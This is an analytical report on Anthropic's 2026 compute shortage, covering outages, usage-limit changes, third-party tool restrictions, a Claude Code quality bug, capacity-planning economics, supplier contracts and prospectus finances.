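Anthropic's outages became more frequent from mid-February, The Decoder reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Some business customers left as a result. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, told the *Journal* that he preferred Opus 4.6 but had switched to OpenAI because Anthropic "just goes down all the time".

The *Journal* put the availability of Anthropic's API at 98.95% for the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives 99.05% for the 90 days to late April. For comparison, Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem* cites an average of about 99.97% for the three largest cloud providers in 2024. Over 90 days, these percentages correspond to the following amounts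 of lost time:

| Availability | What it describes | Time lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 98.95% | Claude API, to 8 April | 22 h 41 min |
| 99.05% | Claude API, to late April | 20 h 31 min |
| 99.97% | Average of the three largest cloud providers, 2024 | 39 min |
| 99.99% | Common standard for cloud services | 13 min |

The periods covered by the two Claude figures overlap by more than two months, so the small difference between the figures is weak evidence of improvement. The earlier period begins around 8 January and includes most of that month's outages. Uptime Institute used the availability Anthropic reported instead of sending its own test requests, so its figures would not count an outage that never reached the status page. They also would not count a failure like the one on 11 March, which stopped people from signing in but left the API running. Claude Code subscribers may therefore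 have lost more time than the table shows.

Availability figures also don't distinguish outages caused by a shortage of servers from those caused by mistakes. The Information attributed the decline to server capacity not keeping up with demand. Venkat Venkataramani, a vice president at OpenAI, told Runtime that across the industry, the speed of growth causes more trouble than the size of the systems. A company that keeps adding servers and users has to keep changing its software, and every change can introduce a fault.

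### Lower limits at peak hours

On March 26, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code at Anthropic, announced on X that free, Pro and Max users would use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time (12:00 to 18:00 UTC). Weekly limits stayed the same. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quotes his reason, "to manage growing demand for Claude", and his estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Pro subscribers were the most affected, and only about 2% of those on the $200 Max plan would notice a difference.

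Shihipar did not say how much faster the allowance would run out. If the peak rate were one and a half times the normal rate, work that usually used up the allowance in five hours would use it up in three hours and 20 minutes. The subscriber could do the remaining work in the evening, because the weekly allowance had not changed.

This made the measure better suited to a shortage of serving capacity than the weekly limits of 2025 were. The chosen hours cover the morning in New York and the afternoon in much of Europe, which is also when the capacity shortage of 21 January began. Shihipar advised people to move heavy background jobs to quieter times, which helps someone with a long automated task but not a programmer in New York who needs Claude Code during the working day.

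Anthropic had first tried an incentive, doubling the five-hour allowance outside the same peak hours from 13 to 28 March, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Free, Pro, Max and Team users got the increase, but Enterprise customers did not. TechRadar criticised Anthropic for announcing the temporary increase through its official Claude account but the reduction through a post by one engineer, after days of unanswered complaints.

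On 6 May, less than six weeks after the peak-hour reduction began, Anthropic removed it for Claude Code users on the Pro and Max plans, who were the most likely to notice it. It also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes both changes to newly contracted capacity, which supports the view that the company had imposed the reduction because it was short of compute.

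### Third-party tools lose the flat rate

Anthropic's January block had stopped tools from posing as Claude Code, but people were still running third-party tools on their Claude subscriptions. The most prominent was now OpenClaw, a free program that can keep an agent working day and night. From 4 April, Anthropic required subscribers to buy extra usage or pay through the API if they wanted to use Claude in OpenClaw or similar tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts on extra usage and refunds for those who wanted to leave.

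Anthropic gave capacity as the reason. It told customers in an email that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems" (quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, 2026). Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

An agent that runs all day takes up capacity during every peak, though it also runs at night, when servers are less busy. But the change saved compute only if it led people to use these tools less. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that the change also gave Anthropic more control over its profit margins.

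Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying his program's popular features and then shutting out the open-source original. He said that he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to change Anthropic's mind but had only delayed the change by a week. OpenClaw users could still use Claude, though they now had to pay by the token. Steinberger also acknowledged that Cherny had tried to make the change easier for them. Cherny had written improvements to OpenClaw's use of prompt caching that lowered their costs, which suggests that the tool had been using more capacity than its work required.

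In May Anthropic announced that subscribers could use third-party tools again, but only with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes an angry response, with some subscribers saying they would move to Codex. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that use through third-party apps still counted against a subscriber's ordinary limits, which means the April rule was no longer in force.

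### Claude Code disappears from the Pro plan

On 21 April, visitors to Anthropic's pricing page found that the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code, a change the company had not announced. The cheapest plan that included it was Max, at $100. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, then said on X that the company was running a test on about 2% of new individual customers and that existing subscribers would keep their access.

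Willison did not believe this at first, because everyone he asked was seeing the new page. Within hours Anthropic restored the old version, and Avasare said that changing the public page and the documentation for such a small test had been a mistake. Willison (2026) observed in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that the test seemed to be continuing out of sight. The higher limits of 6 May included Pro subscribers, which shows that Claude Code stayed in the Pro plan, whatever happened to the test.

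Avasare explained the test by saying that people now used Claude very differently. He said that Anthropic had designed Max for heavy chat use, before Claude Code and Cowork existed, and had since made small adjustments such as weekly limits and tighter limits at peak hours. "Our current plans weren't built for this," he wrote. His explanation is as much about the cost of flat-rate subscriptions as about a shortage of chips. Cowork runs on the same foundations as Claude Code, but it stayed in the Pro plan during the test. If Anthropic had only wanted to reduce the load from agents, it would have had good reason to remove both.

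Willison paid $200 a month and thought it good value. He objected because he taught Claude Code to journalists and others who could not afford $100, and he would have to teach Codex instead if Anthropic went ahead. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, promised the same day that Codex would remain in OpenAI's free and $20 plans, and said OpenAI had "the compute and efficient models to support it".

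But OpenAI was also short of compute. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was closing its video app Sora partly to free capacity for coding and business products. GitHub had stopped accepting new customers for several Copilot plans, and the hourly price of AI chips on the open rental market had risen by 48%. Anthropic could not easily have solved its problem that spring by renting more chips.

### The dispute over quality

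Anthropic began receiving complaints in early March that Claude's work had become worse, and they continued for weeks. Subscribers said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, forgot what it had been doing, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Some also hit their usage limits unexpectedly fast. They reported these problems through Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online.

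Many people suspected that Anthropic was secretly making Claude worse because it lacked compute, and Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that some of Anthropic's competitors were spreading the same theory. Cherny replied that the company had lowered Claude's default "effort" to medium because users had complained that it spent too many tokens on each task. Many users answered that Anthropic had not drawn enough attention to the change.

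Anthropic published a full explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April. It attributes the decline in quality to three changes in the software around the model, which affected Claude Code, Cowork and a kit for building agents, but not the API. As in its fault report of September 2025, Anthropic denied that it ever degrades its models on purpose.

| Change | In effect | Models | Effect on compute |
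|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Saved some |
| Old reasoning removed after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Meant to save some, but a bug caused extra work |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Meant to save some |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Less reasoning uses fewer tokens, which makes answers faster and cheaper but usually somewhat worse. Anthropic had set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then found that Claude thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, and it also made subscribers' limits last longer. Anthropic made medium the default and explained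 the change in a message inside Claude Code. Users could choose a higher setting, but most never did, even after Anthropic made the option easier to see. The company eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and restored high effort.

The change that removed old reasoning had a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the context, so the reasons for its previous choices are available at each step. A session left idle for more than an hour misses the cache anyway, so Anthropic meant to remove the old reasoning once, when the user returned, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, Claude Code removed it again at every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude could lose even the reasoning for that task and continue without a record of why it had started.

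The bug also made later requests miss the prompt cache, because each removal changed the context. Anthropic believes this explains the reports of limits running out too fast. The change was meant to save compute, but it increased the load on the servers during a shortage.

Subscribers had little chance of working this out themselves. Anthropic released the faulty change on 26 March, the same day Shihipar announced the lower limits at peak hours, and the doubled allowance for quiet hours ended two days later. Someone whose allowance ran out early at the end of March could have been affected by all three. The bug can't have caused the complaints about limits that came before 26 March.

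Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most terminal sessions. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

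Opus 4.7 tended to produce long answers, so Anthropic told Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing beforehand had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ (2026) notes that the drop was discovered only during the investigation. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after four days.

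None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, yet Fortune reported widespread complaints on the 14th. Many of those complaints probably concerned earlier weeks, and anyone who had not updated Claude Code after 10 April would still have had the bug. But some complaints may have had other causes that Anthropic did not find, or may have reflected disappointment unrelated to any fault.

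Anthropic responded by resetting every subscriber's usage limits. It promised to have more of its employees use the public version of Claude Code, to test each change to Claude's instructions more widely, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. Willison (2026) accepted the explanation and concluded that the complaints had been justified but the models had not caused the problems.

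As far as outsiders can judge, the charge that Anthropic secretly replaced its models with weaker ones was wrong. There is no good evidence for it, and the bug fits the reports of forgetfulness and fast-draining limits much better than a weaker model would. However, when Anthropic lowered the default effort level in March, it knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed and lower token use. It told users about the change, though many missed the message. Its denial that it degraded the model is true only if lowering the effort doesn't count as degrading it.

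Suspicion continued after the explanation, partly because Anthropic was openly short of compute. The company told Fortune (2026), in a statement published on 24 April, that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". It did not connect this with the decline in quality. Still, long reasoning takes longer on busy servers, so the shortage may have contributed to the delays that led Anthropic to lower the default effort.

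## May to July 2026: the growth forecast and the purchase of capacity

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the shortage on 6 May at the company's developer conference in San Francisco. He said that Anthropic had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of "80x" in the first quarter. He called this the reason for Anthropic's "difficulties with compute", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. He hoped that growth would slow to "a mere 10x", according to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*.

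### What 80-fold growth means

To annualise a quarter's growth is to work out how much a company would grow in a year at the same pace. Growth compounds from one quarter to the next, so the quarterly figure is the fourth root of the yearly one:

80^(1/4) ≈ 2.99

10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78

Demand therefore roughly tripled between the start of January and the end of March, while the top of Anthropic's plan allowed for a 1.78-fold increase. This left demand at about 1.7 times the highest level in the plan at the end of the quarter. VentureBeat reported an eightfold gap, but it compared yearly growth rates. Demand would have reached eight times the plan only if it had kept tripling every quarter until December.

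Some reports misstated the 80-fold annualised growth. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (2026) would imply a run rate of $720 billion, since Anthropic started the year at about $9 billion, though the article correctly describes the growth as annualised. A video description reproduced by CEOInterviews calls it "80x year-on-year growth", which would have meant a run rate of at least $80 billion, since the run rate was already $1 billion in January 2025. The actual run rate in April 2026 was $30 billion.

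The table compares the run rates collected by VentureBeat with steady tenfold yearly growth from $9 billion.

| Time in 2026 | Reported run rate | Tenfold yearly growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $9 billion | $9 billion | 1 |
| 12 February | $14 billion | $11.8 billion | 1.19 |
| Early March | $19 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.45 |
| April | $30 billion | $16–19 billion | 1.6–1.9 |

Tripling by the end of March would give $27 billion, which fits this series well. OpenAI has argued that the $30 billion figure is about $8 billion too high because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies instead of its own share. If so, the business would be smaller, but its growth rate would be the same as long as Anthropic counted the same way throughout.

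Later financial filings also show very fast growth. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists the changes in quarterly revenue from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. These imply that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, a 2.4-fold increase, or about 36-fold annualised. In the third quarter revenue grew 1.47-fold, or less than fivefold annualised. Amodei was right that the pace would not last, and within two quarters it had fallen below the highest rate in his plan.

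Amodei gave a single figure for usage and revenue combined, and there is no comparable series for usage alone. If usage did triple, it would have filled even a service with plenty of spare capacity. For example, if Anthropic's servers were 60% full at the start of January and capacity then grew at the top rate in the plan, demand would have reached 101% of capacity by the end of March.

The gap was much smaller in January. If demand grew steadily through the quarter, it was about 8% above the top of the plan on 14 January, the day of the long outage, and about 13% above it on 21 January. An excess of that size would strain a service only if it was already near capacity. The missed forecast therefore explains the tighter limits of March and April better than it explains the January outages.

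The shortfall may have been larger than these figures suggest, because Anthropic may not have bought enough capacity for tenfold growth. In a February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, mainly about computing capacity for 2027, Amodei said the company's purchases "won't capture the full 10x a year". By June he was describing the plan as tenfold yearly growth in compute, according to CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

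### Why new capacity takes so long

A new data centre can't run until it has chips, a building with cooling and a large supply of electricity. Amodei estimated that building or reserving one takes one to two years. On that schedule, Anthropic had to order much of its early 2026 capacity in 2024 or early 2025, when its run rate was around $1 billion or less.

The three parts also require different commitments. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Securing sites and power early and choosing the chips later can limit the risk. Cape Fear Advisors describe Anthropic doing this in its programme for leasing dedicated data centres. Suppliers can still miss their dates if they fail to get financing, facilities or regulatory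 approval.

Renting chips in an existing data centre is much faster than building a new one. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei called the market "liquid" and said that a company with enough demand could get compute, though it "might just take a month or two". He was talking about buying capacity, whereas his longer estimate was for building it. Renting requires somebody else to have spare chips, however, and rental prices had risen sharply that spring. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

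### The risk of buying too much

In December 2025, before the shortage became severe, Amodei said he didn't know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He called this spread a "cone of uncertainty". Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little compute and could go bankrupt if it bought too much. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so the total for the year was likely to be around or above the top of his range.

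On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei used round numbers to illustrate the danger of buying too much compute. Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of about $10 billion. If that grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion by December and $1 trillion a year later. If the company committed to $1 trillion a year of compute on that basis, it would be unable to pay even with $800 billion of revenue, and fivefold annual growth would bring in only $250 billion. Amodei therefore accepted some risk that demand would exceed Anthropic's capacity.

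The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that this caution did not fit Amodei's prediction that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within a few years. Patel thought such systems would justify spending trillions of dollars on compute, and that a company buying less could fall behind a rival that bought more. Amodei answered that the industry could not produce that much hardware so soon, and that a company could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if the technology arrived a year later than expected.

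In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz also noticed the mismatch but largely accepted the financial argument. He thought a company growing tenfold a year had to be somewhat conservative, because overextending could destroy it.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has fixed commitments to its suppliers, while its customers can stop buying at any time. This mismatch makes the risk greater. Amodei told Bloomberg that raising money from investors gave the company a buffer against this uncertainty.

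In the same interview he denied that Anthropic had bought too little "by any reasonable standard". He said planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because with tenfold growth the company would have had eight times the capacity it needed. This is a good argument, but Anthropic could have avoided the spring shortage without planning for 80-fold growth, since at the end of March it needed about 1.7 times the top of its plan. Whether it should have bought a larger margin depends on how the cost of running short compares with the cost of unused chips.

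### How much capacity should a company buy?

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and Co the loss on each unit left over. Let F be the probability that demand will be no higher than the amount already ordered. Ordering one more unit gains Cu with probability 1 − F and loses Co with probability F. More units are worth ordering as long as (1 − F)·Cu is greater than F·Co, so the seller should stop at the level where

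F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which $50 billion of compute for serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of compute that customers need brings in $3 of revenue and $2 of profit, so Cu = 2. Each dollar of compute they don't need is lost, so Co = 1. F is therefore 2/3, which means the company should buy enough capacity to have a two-thirds chance of meeting all demand, leaving a one-third chance of running short.

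For example, suppose a company can serve its current customers with compute that costs $1 billion a year and brings in $3 billion. It estimates a 15% chance that demand will grow twofold, 25% fourfold, 20% sixfold, 15% eightfold, 15% tenfold and 10% twentyfold. The table shows the results of buying different amounts of compute.

| Capacity, compared with present needs | Chance that it is enough | Average profit | Profit if demand only doubles |
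|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 40% | $7.1 billion | $2 billion |
| 6 times | 60% | $8.7 billion | $0 |
| 8 times | 75% | $9.1 billion | −$2 billion |
| 10 times | 90% | $8.6 billion | −$4 billion |
| 20 times | 100% | $1.6 billion | −$14 billion |

Buying eight times the present capacity gives the highest average profit. It is also the first level in the table with at least a two-thirds chance of being enough. A company that follows the rule will still run short one time in four, so a shortage alone does not prove that it planned badly. Buying for tenfold growth would reduce the average profit only slightly, but buying for twentyfold growth would remove most of it.

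The answer depends on the costs. If unused capacity could push the company towards bankruptcy, each spare unit might do twice as much damage. Co would then be 2, F would fall to 1/2, and the company should buy six times its present capacity. But a shortage can also drive customers away for good, as it did with Retool. If that raised Cu to 4 and Co stayed at 1, F would be 4/5 and the company should buy ten times its present capacity.

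Unlike a newspaper seller, an AI company can use spare chips to train new models, which lowers the cost of buying too much. It can also rent extra chips at short notice. If these cost one and a half times the normal price, the company loses only the extra half-dollar per unit when it runs short. Cu would then be 0.5, F would be 1/3, and buying four times the present capacity in advance would be enough. This works only if the extra chips are available when the company needs them.

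Outsiders can't use the rule to check Anthropic's decision, because the company has not published the probabilities it assigned to different levels of demand. The decision was also more complicated than the rule assumes, since Anthropic buys capacity repeatedly and under contracts of different lengths.

### The contracts

Anthropic listed its main computing agreements on 6 May, when it announced the deal with SpaceX. It measured most of them by the electricity the data centres can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW).

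| Supplier | Size | Price | Start | Usable in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Over $100 billion in ten years | 2026 | Nearly 1 GW by the end of the year |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | Not given in the May announcement | 2027 | None |
| SpaceX | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | May 2026 | All of Colossus 1 and some of Colossus 2 |

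The Amazon, Google and Colossus 1 agreements total up to 10.3 GW. Only about 1.3 GW was due by the end of 2026, and in May and June the only large, dated addition was SpaceX's. Anthropic's announcement also listed $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud service and a $50 billion data-centre investment with Fluidstack, but gave no start dates for them.

Amazon and Anthropic made their agreement in April, and Amazon also agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Part of that money could return to Amazon as payment for computing. On the podcast, Amodei put the cost of one gigawatt at very roughly $10–15 billion a year. At that price, $100 billion would pay for 0.7 to 1 GW over ten years, though Amazon's own chips may be cheaper. This suggests that Anthropic did not firmly order all 5 GW.

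The agreement with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on its TPUs, could not help with the shortage of 2026. Its cost is also hard to isolate. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110.0 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. An earlier draft of the prospectus put Broadcom's TPUs at more than $160 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These autumn totals may include other contracts, so dividing them by 5 GW would not give a reliable price.

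SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could supply chips immediately. It had bought Musk's AI company xAI in February and with it Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" months earlier, but he was willing to lease it the data centre because, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

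At the earlier estimate of about 15 long coding sessions per eight-chip server, 220,000 H100 chips could hold roughly 400,000 sessions at once. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Claude's design differs from that of the model used for the earlier estimate and Colossus 1 also contains newer chips.

Anthropic expected to have the chips within the month and planned to use them for Pro and Max subscribers. But the higher limits for Claude Code took effect on the day of the announcement, so the company evidently had enough capacity to start before all the new chips were available, or was confident that they would arrive soon. It also raised the API limits for its Opus models.

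On 20 May the companies expanded the deal. Anthropic's Tom Brown announced that it would add newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 throughout June, as quoted in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The same day, SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 35 months at the full rate come to $43.75 billion, consistent with the total of nearly $45 billion in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

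The fee of $15 billion a year covers both data centres, although some accounts attach it to Colossus 1 alone. When only the Colossus 1 deal was public, an analyst told Fortune that it could bring SpaceX $3–4 billion a year. Amodei's rough price for a gigawatt gives a similar figure for 300 MW. The full fee is about four times that, so most of it must pay for Colossus 2 or for getting the chips quickly.

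Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so neither was firmly committed to stay until 2029. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that under the terms SpaceX described in June, notice could not begin until about August, and either company could have left by early November. This reduced Anthropic's risk of buying too much, because once it could give notice, unneeded capacity would cost it three months of fees, or $3.75 billion, instead of the full price. But SpaceX could also take the chips back, and Musk said his company had asked for the short term.

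The companies later extended the arrangement. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that their deals between May and October were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, neither side could give notice before January 2027.

### The staged release of Fable 5

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest model for the general public. Paid subscribers could use it at no extra charge until 22 June. After that they might have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had more capacity, according to the Free Press Journal. The temporary access let the company see how much people used the model before deciding whether to include it in a flat price.

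Anthropic postponed the deadline more than once. On 12 July, Willison (2026) quoted an extension to 19 July that let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. He recalled that the company had originally cited compute constraints and had wanted to know more about demand and available capacity before committing itself.

The permanent terms took effect on 20 July and depended on the plan. Max and Team Premium subscribers could use up to half of their limits on Fable 5. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to pay for it with usage credits, and received a one-time credit of $100. At the $15 to $20 a day that Couch's use of Claude Code cost in January, the credit would have lasted five to seven days, or less if Fable 5 cost more than the model he was using.

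Max subscribers also lost some access, because a temporary 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits ended at the same time. If the normal weekly allowance is 100 units, a subscriber had 150 during the increase and could use 75 on Fable 5. From 20 July they had 100 and could use 50 on Fable 5. The Decoder described the new Fable 5 limits as sharply reduced, but the model's share of the allowance was still half, and the limits fell by a third because the temporary increase ended.

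Anthropic said that demand for Fable 5 had been much higher than it expected, which made it hard to predict how much capacity the model would need. Android Authority reports that the company presented the staged release as a way to avoid giving everyone access at once and then providing poor service. Anthropic also acknowledged that the changing terms had frustrated users, and said it was still adding capacity.

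A shortage explains why Anthropic hesitated, but competition probably influenced its final decision. The company had originally planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions altogether. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argued that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had made this plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to find the chips. Amodei had told Patel in February that if customers need more compute than a company expected, less remains for research.

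## August to December 2026: the prospectus, new limits and continuing outages

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned share sale, setting out its finances and risks for investors. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gave outsiders official accounts up to 30 June, where before they had relied mostly on announcements, leaks and estimates. Anthropic added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

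Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures are more dependable than most in the press, although those for the third quarter are unaudited. The risk warnings need more careful reading, because companies list almost everything that could go wrong. A warning that a supplier might withhold chips doesn't mean that any supplier has done so.

### Revenue and the cost of compute

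Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Compute costs also rose, but far more slowly.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute cost | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | about $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
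| Q2 2025 | about $0.79 billion | about 110% | about $1.4 billion | about $1.80 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | about 75% | about $2.0 billion | about $1.40 |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion | 45–50% | about $3.0 billion | about $1.50 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% | about $3.4 billion | about $0.70 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | at least $5.0 billion | – |

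Parekh gives the cost per dollar for the first and last quarters covered by the October filing. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, puts compute costs for all of 2025 at $7.33 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. The entries marked "about" are estimates based on these totals and on reported growth rates and ratios. The last compute entry is a minimum because it counts only what Anthropic rented at short notice.

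Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew more than fivefold while spending on compute nearly doubled. Anthropic could have managed this by using its chips more fully, moving some of them from research to customers, making its models cheaper to run or earning more per token. It also turned some use away, as the tighter limits of March and April show.

Anthropic's compute spending covers training as well as inference. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. That would be about a quarter of all compute spending, and it would mean that serving a dollar's worth of business cost about 15 cents, down from nearly 90 cents. These figures are uncertain, because the same article gives $9.7 billion for research computing in that half-year, which is more than the $8.945 billion Anthropic spent on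 compute and infrastructure altogether. If the $2.4 billion is right, revenue rose to 14 times its level of a year earlier while the cost of serving customers rose to about 2.4 times, and the load on the servers probably grew much less than revenue did.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

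Rijo does not give the price difference between this compute and similar capacity under long contracts. If it cost one and a half times as much, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, or a tenth of the quarter's revenue, to make up for capacity it hadn't ordered earlier.

The much larger net losses in the prospectus have little to do with computing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic pays out no cash.

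### Dependence on suppliers

In the draft that Reuters reported on in September, Anthropic predicted that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". The prediction fits the company's experience in spring 2026. It also suits a company asking investors to pay for more data centres, since it implies customers will buy whatever capacity the company adds.

Most of Anthropic's compute comes from companies whose interests may conflict with its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, rent computing to it, resell and use its models, and compete with them. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage. They can also see how much compute Anthropic uses, which might help them plan competing products.

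Anthropic spreads this risk by using several suppliers and four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Its software, which took years to build, assigns work to the different chips. If one supplier has a problem, Anthropic can in principle move requests to another. But each family of chips can have its own faults, and two of the faults in August and September 2025 occurred only on Google's chips. Moving an agent's session to different servers can also require processing its whole context again.

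Anthropic is also leasing chips for data centres dedicated to its own use, through its Anthropic Direct programme. Partners find the sites and electricity and run the buildings. Rent over the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic expects these centres to replace its expensive short-term compute, but only as they open. They would also make Anthropic less dependent on the three cloud companies, though Google and Broadcom would still supply many of the chips.

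### What the totals for compute count

Press reports in September and October gave very different totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend on compute. Most of these totals are compatible because they cover different contracts as of different dates.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft | Six suppliers, including contracts that either side can cancel |
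| $269 billion | October filing | The cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $441 billion | October filing | The part of seven contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| About $800 billion | October filing | The amounts for individual suppliers, added up by commentators |
| $895.4 billion | November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing |

The items on Almazora's list add up to the $518 billion. Google accounts for $111.1 billion, Amazon for $110 billion, Microsoft for $31.4 billion and equipment leases connected with Broadcom for $161.2 billion. These four amounts total $413.7 billion, or 80% of the list, and Anthropic owes them almost regardless of how much computing it uses. The rest consists of up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, mostly cancellable at 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for AMD.

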